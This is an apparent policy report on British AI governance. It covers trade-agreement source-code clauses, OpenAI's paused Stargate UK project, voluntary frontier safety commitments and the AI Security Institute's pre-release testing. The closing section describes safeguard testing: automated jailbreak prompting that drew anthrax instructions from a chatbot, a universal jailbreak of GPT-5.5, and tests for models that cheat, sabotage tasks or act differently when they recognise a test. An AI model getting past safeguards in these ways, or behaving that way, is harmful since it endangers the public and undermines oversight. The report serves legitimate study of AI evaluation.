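The relevant clause is a promise not to require access to a company's source code, the instructions that programmers write. It protects trade secrets by stopping a government from demanding code as a condition of market entry and passing it to a local rival. *Source code a trade related barrier to the right to repair* describes such clauses in the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP and in the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada. Britain belongs to CPTPP and has a similar clause with Japan, which an industry witness welcomed in evidence to the UK Parliament. But Britain's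 clauses protect companies based in the signatory countries, and most frontier developers are based in the US, which signed neither agreement.

In earlier US–UK talks, American negotiators proposed considering algorithms and trade secrets as well as source code, Common Dreams (2019) reported, citing leaked papers. According to CCIA, some of the Trump administration's recent trade agreements also prohibit forced transfers of "other proprietary technologies" as a condition of market access.

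This might obstruct compulsory testing, depending on what the testers need. In the simplest kind of test, they send a model thousands of requests and examine its answers, which requires no source code. They may also want a version with its safeguards switched off, details of how the company trained it, or the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, so a clause limited to source code would probably not cover them, but one that covered "other proprietary technologies" might well do so.

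These clauses generally restrict what a government can demand as a condition of selling software. A rule on supply would impose such a condition if it made access to the code part of a compulsory test before release. A rule on development would be less likely to conflict with these clauses, because it does not depend on a sale.

The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, argued against such clauses in *The Price of the Deal* in October 2026, which AFTINET summarises in *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*. The coalition says that all recent American trade agreements contain rules protecting source code and algorithms, and that these rules make it significantly harder to require safety testing, independent audits or information about how AI systems work. It also warns that Ofcom could have more difficulty getting information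 about platforms' algorithms, and that companies could challenge the Digital Services Tax under broad rules against discrimination even if the agreement doesn't mention the tax.

CCIA argues that a ban on forced disclosure of source code "does not preclude robust testing and certification" because, it says, there is broad agreement that testers can work without the code. It also says that developers can explain how a system reaches its decisions without publishing the code. It wants an agreement that bans forced disclosure but still allows appropriate regulatory testing.

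Much then depends on the exceptions. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, as long as it guards against leaks. Investigating one model after an accident would clearly count as specific, but a standing duty to hand over information about every new frontier model might not. CPTPP's clause covers only mass-market software and leaves out software used for critical infrastructure. Trade agreements usually also let a government protect its essential security interests, which could cover tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

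CCIA is probably right about the tests that need only the model's answers, and the Trade Justice Movement has a stronger case on audits and deeper access. Internal European Commission documents obtained by the law professor Kristina Irion show that a digital trade agreement has already led the EU to narrow the access to source code that it planned to give authorities and outside auditors under an AI law (*How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*).

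A clause agreed now could also rule out methods that testers later need. Nobody yet knows what an effective audit of a complex model will require, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) points out. The brief recommends dropping such clauses or rewriting them to allow for AI regulation. Britain could rewrite a clause to state that compulsory testing of frontier models, including access to weights, is not a forced disclosure.

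US Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused AI firms of turning contested regulatory questions into trade concessions that escape public scrutiny (Stanciuc, 2026, *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*). The same could happen unintentionally in Britain if the officials who negotiate the trade text are not the ones who would have to write the safety law.

### Computing capacity or dependence

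Supporters of the deal say it brings investment that Britain could not easily have funded itself. Nvidia and its partners planned to install 120,000 advanced chips, the company's largest deployment in Europe. The supercomputer at Loughton was to have more than 23,000 chips and be the biggest in the country. The government said a new AI Growth Zone in the North East, an area designated for data centres, could create more than 5,000 jobs, and Google projected that its spending would create 8,250 jobs a year at British businesses. These forecasts come from parties with an interest in the deal. But Britain lacks the scale to take part in the most advanced AI development alone, and even a sceptical article, e-mc2.gr's *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, accepts that American investment is essential in that respect.

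The same article raises the concern that British firms will be left to "fight over the leftovers" while American companies take the most lucrative work. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) emphasises lock-in, where an organisation that builds its systems on one American company's cloud finds it expensive to leave. RUSI calls the deal a win for Labour's AI ambitions but warns that courting the companies could put British regulatory power at risk.

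That last claim has two versions, which need different evidence. The first is that the companies gain leverage over ministers, because a company that has promised billions can hint that it may not spend them. This is most plausible before construction. Once Microsoft has paid for a building and a grid connection in Essex, it cannot move them to Norway, so its threats become less convincing. But most of the pledges run for years, so ministers will have undelivered promises to worry about for most of this decade.

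There is better evidence for the other version, that the American government gains leverage over Britain. Washington has already suspended the memorandum once to apply pressure on unrelated subjects. Its strongest source of leverage is tariffs. Under the wider agreement, Britain pays nothing on aerospace goods and pharmaceuticals, pays 10% on cars within a quota, and has avoided the 50% that other countries pay on steel and aluminium, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). Manufacturers would lose those terms in a dispute over technology whether or not Microsoft had built anything at Loughton. Britain's exposure to Washington on trade is therefore mostly older than the data centres and separate from them.

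Having the chips on British soil gives the UK only limited control over its access to AI. American companies own many of the chips and decide who may use them, and the best models that run on them are also American. A data centre in Hertfordshire would not have restored access to the Anthropic models that the US blocked for foreigners in June 2026.

In September 2026 executives from firms including BT, HPE and Leonardo asked Burnham for more than £20 billion over five years for "sovereign AI", meaning computing, energy and models under British control. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that the executives wrote that countries without these risk depending on decisions "determined elsewhere". Several signatories would expect to win some of the contracts, and HPE is American. The government's existing Sovereign AI fund has £500 million, while Microsoft alone has pledged slightly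 more than £20 billion.

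## OpenAI's paused data centre project, Stargate UK

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its part of the September 2025 investment package, and named regulation as one of the reasons. No other American frontier developer has so clearly cited regulation when holding back an investment in Britain. OpenAI did not say in its statement which regulation it meant, and the one example it gave a journalist was copyright.

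### What OpenAI had planned

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of new data centres, mostly in the United States. For the British branch, Nscale, a London company that builds and runs data centres, would install Nvidia's chips and OpenAI would rent them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says that the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means taking capacity that another company has built, so OpenAI had promised only to consider renting the chips.

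OpenAI never disclosed how much it would spend on Stargate UK, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The £31 billion in the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* is the value of the whole package of American pledges, rather than Stargate UK alone.

The chips were meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain for customers who care which country's law covers their data. OpenAI gave public services, finance, research and national security as examples.

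Press reports named two sites, Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Blyth on the Northumberland coast. Both are in the North East AI Growth Zone. The government offers developers in these zones help with planning permission and grid connections, and cheaper electricity from 2027. By April 2026 it had named five zones and expected the projects in them to create more than 15,000 jobs by 2030, Verdict reported. The zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales had no private investors yet.

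### Which regulation OpenAI meant

OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made "long-term infrastructure investment" possible. In the same statement, it praised the government's ambitions for AI and said it was expanding its staff in Britain. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* has the fullest text of the statement.

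Politico had broken the story the day before. OpenAI told Politico that investment decisions depended on several factors, including predictable rules on issues such as copyright, according to Knobloch in *High energy costs and regulations*. Those issues could include others besides copyright, but OpenAI did not mention safety rules for frontier models, compulsory testing or the frontier AI bill in any of the statements that these outlets quote.

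Quinn, in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, linked the pause to the lack of an AI law. In his interpretation, OpenAI was waiting for government legislation, and Labour's failure to produce its promised law had left such companies in "regulatory limbo". Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, made a similar argument in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. He wanted a broad AI bill because he thought clear rules would help companies build data centres, but he already expected the King's Speech in May to leave it out.

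### The copyright dispute

Developers train models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and must copy the works to do so. British law generally requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work. It makes an exception for analysing works by computer, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trained a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed books would therefore risk being sued.

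The government had wanted a wider copyright exception that would let developers use works unless the owners opted out, a proposal that became linked to the frontier AI bill in 2025. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it. In March 2026 ministers dropped the proposal without replacing it, leaving the existing law in place. OpenAI paused Stargate UK a few weeks later.

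The timing makes copyright a plausible grievance, but a less obvious reason to stop this particular project. The Next Web argues that a data centre "creates legal jurisdiction", so OpenAI could face liabilities in Britain that it does not face at home. Yet OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run models. Much like a rule on development, the restriction on copying for training applies mainly where the copying happens, so OpenAI could train a model in Texas and run it on Tyneside.

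Copyright owners might argue that a model trained abroad still infringes their rights in Britain. They could sue OpenAI there with or without a data centre, because it already has staff in London and millions of British users. Copyright would matter more if OpenAI had hoped to train models at the sites later, but it had not announced any such plan.

In Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*, Amanda Brock, who runs the open technology organisation OpenUK, said it remained to be seen whether copyright was the real reason for the pause or "a convenient excuse". She still criticised the government for failing to decide after years of consultation. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", because the rest of Europe had plenty of regulation and similar copyright problems.

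Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought the concerns about copyright and energy were genuine but unlikely to be the only reasons for the pause. He suggested OpenAI might also be using it to press ministers for clearer policy and more support. If so, it made sense to mention copyright, because ministers had just disappointed the AI companies on it and had not settled the question.

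### How much more the electricity would cost

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, and the one about energy is easier to check. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to The Next Web.

Figures from Nscale (2025) allow a rough estimate of the chips' power needs. At its separate site in Loughton, Essex, the company planned 50 megawatts of capacity for 23,040 Nvidia chips, or about 2.17 kilowatts per chip. It did not specify whether that includes cooling, so the calculation below gives one result with no extra allowance for cooling and another with a fifth added. The calculation is based on the chips running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, which makes the results somewhat too high.

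The fourfold ratio does not give an actual price. For illustration, suppose that a British site pays 24p per kilowatt-hour and an American one pays 6p, a gap of 18p. The extra cost of the first phase is then:

8,000 chips × 2.17 kW × 8,760 hours × £0.18 = about £27 million a year

| | 8,000 chips | 31,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 17 MW | 67 MW |
| Electricity used in a year | 152 GWh | 589 GWh |
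| Extra cost in Britain, cooling included in Nscale's figure | £27 million | £106 million |
| Extra cost in Britain, with a fifth more power for cooling | £33 million | £127 million |
| Effect of each 1p change in the price gap (cooling included) | £1.5 million | £5.9 million |

These sums are probably far more than a developer would spend on publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents, but they are smaller relative to the price of the chips. RUSI put Nvidia's pledge at £11 billion, which is roughly £92,000 for each of 120,000 chips. At that price, 8,000 chips would cost over £700 million, and the extra electricity would add nearly 4% of that every year, or almost a fifth over five years. That is enough to influence where a company builds if it can choose freely.

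Some of Stargate UK's intended customers, such as British agencies that need their data to stay in the country, can't use a cheaper server in Texas, so OpenAI could try to pass the extra cost of a British server on to them. OpenAI had better options for its other customers. It was already working with Nscale on a data centre near Narvik in Norway, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, and Norwegian industrial electricity costs less than a quarter of the British price.

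British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so high prices alone do not explain the pause. But prices were rising in the spring of 2026 because of the war with Iran, and The National noted that Britain was particularly exposed because it relies on gas-fired power stations.

Quinn describes a plan by ministers to cut electricity bills by up to 25% for about 7,000 energy-intensive firms from 2027. It is not clear that data centres would qualify, but the Growth Zones were due to get separate help. A 25% discount would lower the British price in this example to 18p and cut the extra cost by a third, to about £18 million for the smaller project and £71 million for the larger.

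### Money, the grid and a loose commitment

OpenAI had its own reasons to cut spending. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the company was scaling back ambitious plans before listing on the stock market. The month before, it had reportedly abandoned an expansion of its main data centre in Abilene, Texas, where British electricity prices and copyright law played no part. ITPro says talks over the expansion stalled partly because of financing.

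The Next Web saw the British pause as an exception because construction was continuing across the United States and OpenAI had just raised $122 billion. But even a well-funded company can drop its least advanced projects before investors examine its accounts.

Stargate UK had clearly not progressed far when OpenAI paused it. OpenAI was to explore taking the first 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not leased them by the time of the pause, nine days after the quarter ended. Computer Weekly found no planning applications for data centre capacity at Cobalt Park and no construction there. OpenAI's wider agreement with the British government, a memorandum of understanding from July 2025, was non-binding. OpenAI could therefore pause the project without losing much, whatever its main reason.

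In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier Guardian investigation had found a scaffolding yard where Nscale was supposed to be building a supercomputer. The supercomputer was a separate project in Loughton that Nscale was developing with Microsoft, though some reports treat it as part of Stargate UK. The discovery still raises doubts about how quickly Nscale could have built anything for OpenAI.

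Even a determined developer would have struggled to get enough power. Requests for connections to the British grid rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and data centres accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of the queue, according to The Next Web. A company can build a data centre in two years or less but may wait three to eight years for a connection. Cobalt Park already had about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, though other customers may have been using some of it. The first 8,000 chips would have needed about half of that capacity, and 31,000 would have needed nearly twice all of it.

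The approaching share sale and the loose commitment best explain why OpenAI could stop when it did, and the price of electricity explains why it might choose to stop in Britain. Copyright seems to have been a real complaint but a minor obstacle to running models. Britain had no frontier safety law in force and no published bill, so OpenAI could at most have worried about what a future government might do, and it did not express that worry publicly.

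### The project and its sites since the pause

OpenAI paused the data centre but kept investing in staff. The following week, it announced its first permanent London office, which is due to open in 2027 with room for 544 people, RTÉ reported. It employed about 200 there at the time. OpenAI would probably not have made London its largest research centre outside the United States if it had wanted to avoid British regulation in general.

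By early December 2026 OpenAI had apparently neither restarted Stargate UK nor formally cancelled it.

Nscale's position has weakened. In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the Loughton site might not get enough power this decade. On 19 October, Microsoft confirmed that it had left the project, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). The Loughton supercomputer had been the most prominent item in Microsoft's £22 billion pledge. Nscale says it is still committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

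Ministers said in 2025 that the North East Growth Zone could attract up to £20 billion of investment. After a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, the technology department explained that this was an estimate of the extra investment required to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and that no more were planned. EuropeanPowell, who writes under that pseudonym, advised on Spotlight on Corruption's report.

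Developers still plan to build one of Europe's largest data centres at Blyth. In *Is Blyth’s data centre another false dawn?*, Corner (2026) doubts that it will do much for Northumberland, which has already had high hopes for a battery gigafactory. Corner would rather see industries grow from within the region.

Other Growth Zones have done better. In August 2026 the government announced £300 million of investment in the Lanarkshire zone in Scotland, where Dell is setting up a base, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). Dell sells computers, so it has less reason than OpenAI to care about copyright in training data. But both zones are subject to the same national AI policy, so that policy alone cannot explain why investment arrived in Lanarkshire while OpenAI's project stalled on Tyneside.

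## Voluntary commitments and memoranda with AI companies

No British law requires frontier developers to take safety measures, so since 2023 governments have asked them to make voluntary commitments. Because no court can fine a company for breaking one, governments rely on the company's concern for its reputation, officials who keep asking questions, and the threat of legislation if the commitments fail.

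None of this is guaranteed to work. A company's reputation suffers only if outsiders can tell that it has broken its word, which requires a specific promise and published evidence. Officials may treat a company leniently if they want its investment. The threat of a law works only while companies believe it.

### The pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Six published them on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, though a later statement to Parliament lists seven. Fifteen researchers then scored the policies for LCFI, a Cambridge research centre, giving up to two points for each of 42 good practices the government had set out. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which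 may differ from what they did. Some developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by April 2024 three of the four had reportedly not given the UK AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Chinese and Emirati ones, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each signatory undertook to:

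- publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- assess a model's risks before releasing it
- not develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
- explain publicly how it was doing all this, and whether governments or other outsiders had any part in assessing the risks

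The promise not to deploy is weaker than a ban because the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The company can withhold sensitive commercial information and can change its approach later, as long as it explains why in public. CSIS put the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and thought this probably reflected negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

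Britain also gained less access to information than a co-host might have expected. Companies promised that they would share details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, when those details were too sensitive to publish. The text defines a home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States.

### Who published a framework

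On 19 February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' promises, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short in some way. By May, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, still counted 12 that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the 20 signatories as follows.

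| What they published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The large American developers that Britain most wants to attract all published something. None of the three Chinese signatories did, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, and DeepSeek never signed.

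Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave low scores. They acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism was that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept them. Outside reviewers could help check compliance, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission some.

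Officials were still paying attention to the commitments in November 2024, when the British institute led a conference in Berkeley, California, on progress in meeting them, according to McDermid, who directs a safety research centre at the University of York. But companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to an index described in Influence.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

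On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model in the world, free to use. It did not publish a model card at the time, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. Google's head of product for Gemini said in early April that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published the card on 16 April without mentioning outside testers, then added a line about them on 28 April but did not name them. These dates come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

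Ministers were then asked in Parliament whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. On 7 July the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed a framework Google had recently published, but did not say whether the company had complied.

On 29 August PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter accuses Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to say when it would publish safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each release.

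*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind said it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, the company had declined to confirm AISI's involvement. TIME reported that AISI did not get access to the model before its release.

Whether Google broke the commitments is less clear than the letter suggests. They set no deadline for publishing a report on a particular model, and they call for outside testing only "as appropriate". PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before release. PauseAI has a stronger case on the promise to explain what part governments play, because Google took five months to give a simple answer, though Google could argue that it missed no deadline there either.

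Nolan reports that Meta disclosed about as little as Google in its model card for Llama 4, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, and in practice each company decides which of its models count.

### Companies that loosened their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A company worried about losing its lead could invoke that clause often.

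Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the right protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first framework of this kind. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

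Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its protections if competitors did not match them. They add that crossing a threshold brought expensive obligations, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it. The new policy keeps the protections already in place and adds a public risk report every three to six months. But stronger security, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

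This may well conflict with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. Anthropic can reply that signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and it did explain its change at length.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI says the extra security brought "great cost and delays". This is the company's own account. OpenAI was also no longer acting under voluntary promises alone, and in May it had published a document on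 how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

### The three memoranda

Alongside the joint commitments, DSIT signed memoranda with individual companies. Peter Kyle signed the first, with Anthropic, two days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The table draws on the full texts of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

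| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools for government information and services | Find uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" and a version based on England's curriculum |
| Investment and research | Explore work on supply chains, infrastructure and start-ups | May explore joining AI Growth Zones and building research infrastructure | Support automated laboratories; priority for British scientists in using its research tools |
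| Safety | Continue research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | May expand work with AISI and share more technical information | Priority access to frontier models for AISI; joint research |

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Their safety clauses became firmer over the year. The specific examples in OpenAI's memorandum all follow the words "may include", while Google DeepMind's says that AISI will get priority access. It does not commit the company to waiting for test results before releasing a model. None of the memoranda mentions the Seoul commitments or contains a government promise not to legislate.

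The texts also do not make investment and safety work conditional on each other. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, for example, nothing in its memorandum gave it a reason to stop working with AISI.

The two are harder to separate politically. The same department was courting the companies and overseeing the institute that tested their models. Its announcement of the Google DeepMind memorandum, less than four months after the parliamentarians' letter, also advertised £24.25 billion of private technology investment from the previous month (UK government, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that officials who came to rely on OpenAI's tools might favour the company in policy decisions. After Anthropic signed its own memorandum, the government chose it to help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK. This does not show favouritism, but a minister who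 publicly criticises a developer now risks damaging a working relationship.

The Google DeepMind memorandum should survive the abolition of DSIT, because the department acted on behalf of the Crown and the agreement lasts 36 months. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, not the British company that employs the researchers.

### London offices

The government announced OpenAI's memorandum together with a plan to expand its British office. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded in London.

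The memoranda show that both companies value working with AISI, but neither gives it as a reason to open an office, although British ministers would like to think it helped attract them. The companies can also work with AISI from California, where it held its 2024 conference. London's supply of researchers is a more obvious attraction. At most, the offices suggest that voluntary safety work did not deter the companies.

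### Are promises enough?

Governments can obtain voluntary commitments faster than they can pass laws. Companies published policies within two months of Donelan's request, whereas Labour's bill has not appeared after more than two years. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in China and the United Arab Emirates that a British law might struggle to bind, although Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute signed at Seoul and then published no framework. A company can also revise its framework as it learns more about its models, without waiting for Parliament to amend a threshold.

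Voluntary commitments appeal to a government worried about investment mainly because they give companies no reason to leave. The Seoul commitments apply equally whether a company builds in the UK or elsewhere. They also contributed to later regulation, since laws in California, New York and the EU drew on the companies' frameworks.

The objection to voluntary commitments is that nothing happens when a company breaks one. Eight of the 20 signatories did not publish the framework they had promised, and they suffered no formal penalty. The threat of a British law might have pressed companies to comply, but it faded in the same week of February 2025 that the frameworks were due, when Lord Vallance admitted that there was no bill. Six weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The timing may be a coincidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic cited competitors, not British politics,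 when they loosened their frameworks.

Competition is the deeper problem, because it makes safety promises hardest to keep when they matter most. Publishing a framework carries little commercial risk, but a company that holds back a model could lose its lead, and if it does so alone, it could lose customers to a less cautious company. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund accept this reasoning but think it implies that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had made a similar point in the UK government's press release announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He welcomed the commitments but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

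## Testing by the AI Security Institute

The most useful thing frontier developers do voluntarily for Britain is probably letting the AI Security Institute (AISI) examine their models, often before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model without giving it to AISI, and it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models first. Washington dropped the request in October. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so the episode helps show whether not having one protects its access to American models.

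### What the institute is

Rishi Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Earlier that year he had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside government. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company hand over a model, repair it or delay its release. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

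Staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some leaders have ties to the companies whose models the institute tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to run OpenAI's governance team, and Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. These ties probably make developers more willing to share their models, but they also give outsiders a reason to want the test results published.

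The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, three days after it refused to sign the Paris declaration. Adam Beaumont, who was then running AISI, said the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). The remit is still fairly wide. Researchers study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, whether people could lose control of AI systems, and how chatbots change people's political opinions.

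### How a pre-release test works

AISI began pre-release testing in the winter of 2023–24. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some only after their release. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company decides when to share a model and in what form, and it may provide an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to its list of publications.

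The testers measure what the model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. They also try to get past the safeguards that are meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Finally, they study how it behaves when working alone, including whether it cheats, sabotages a task or acts differently when it recognises a test.

Journalists from The New York Times watched the second kind of test in May 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

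Testers can do more if they know how a model's safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the AI Security Institute (AISI) tools that the public cannot use and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It is less clear how much AISI knows about how companies build their models. AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Companies may be describing their methods only in general terms.

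The results go to the company and to some government agencies, including those responsible for national security. AISI publishes part of its work but keeps a lot of it private. It has good reason to, since a full report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals do so. But as a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a company released a model despite a bad result.

The company does not have to act on the findings. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, said that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. They have some reason to, because they get expert testing from people with access to security agencies, and an attacker might later find the same flaws. A company in a hurry could still release the model before fixing a flaw, or never fix it.

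The British and American institutes did this work together for a time. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### What companies changed after testing

The clearest recent example of a company responding to AISI is OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 model AISI evaluated in spring 2026. In six hours, testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the request. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

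OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, evidently in response to the test. AISI could not check how well the final version worked because the version it received was wrongly configured. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on a retest.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

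The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Testers also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted the model before the results appeared, so they cannot have been the reason for the restriction. They were more useful to outside security experts, because they provided an assessment of the danger that did not come from the company selling the model.

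AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI pointed out that its estimate of what frontier models can do can change with a later version of the same model. A pre-release test can therefore go out of date without the company announcing a new model.

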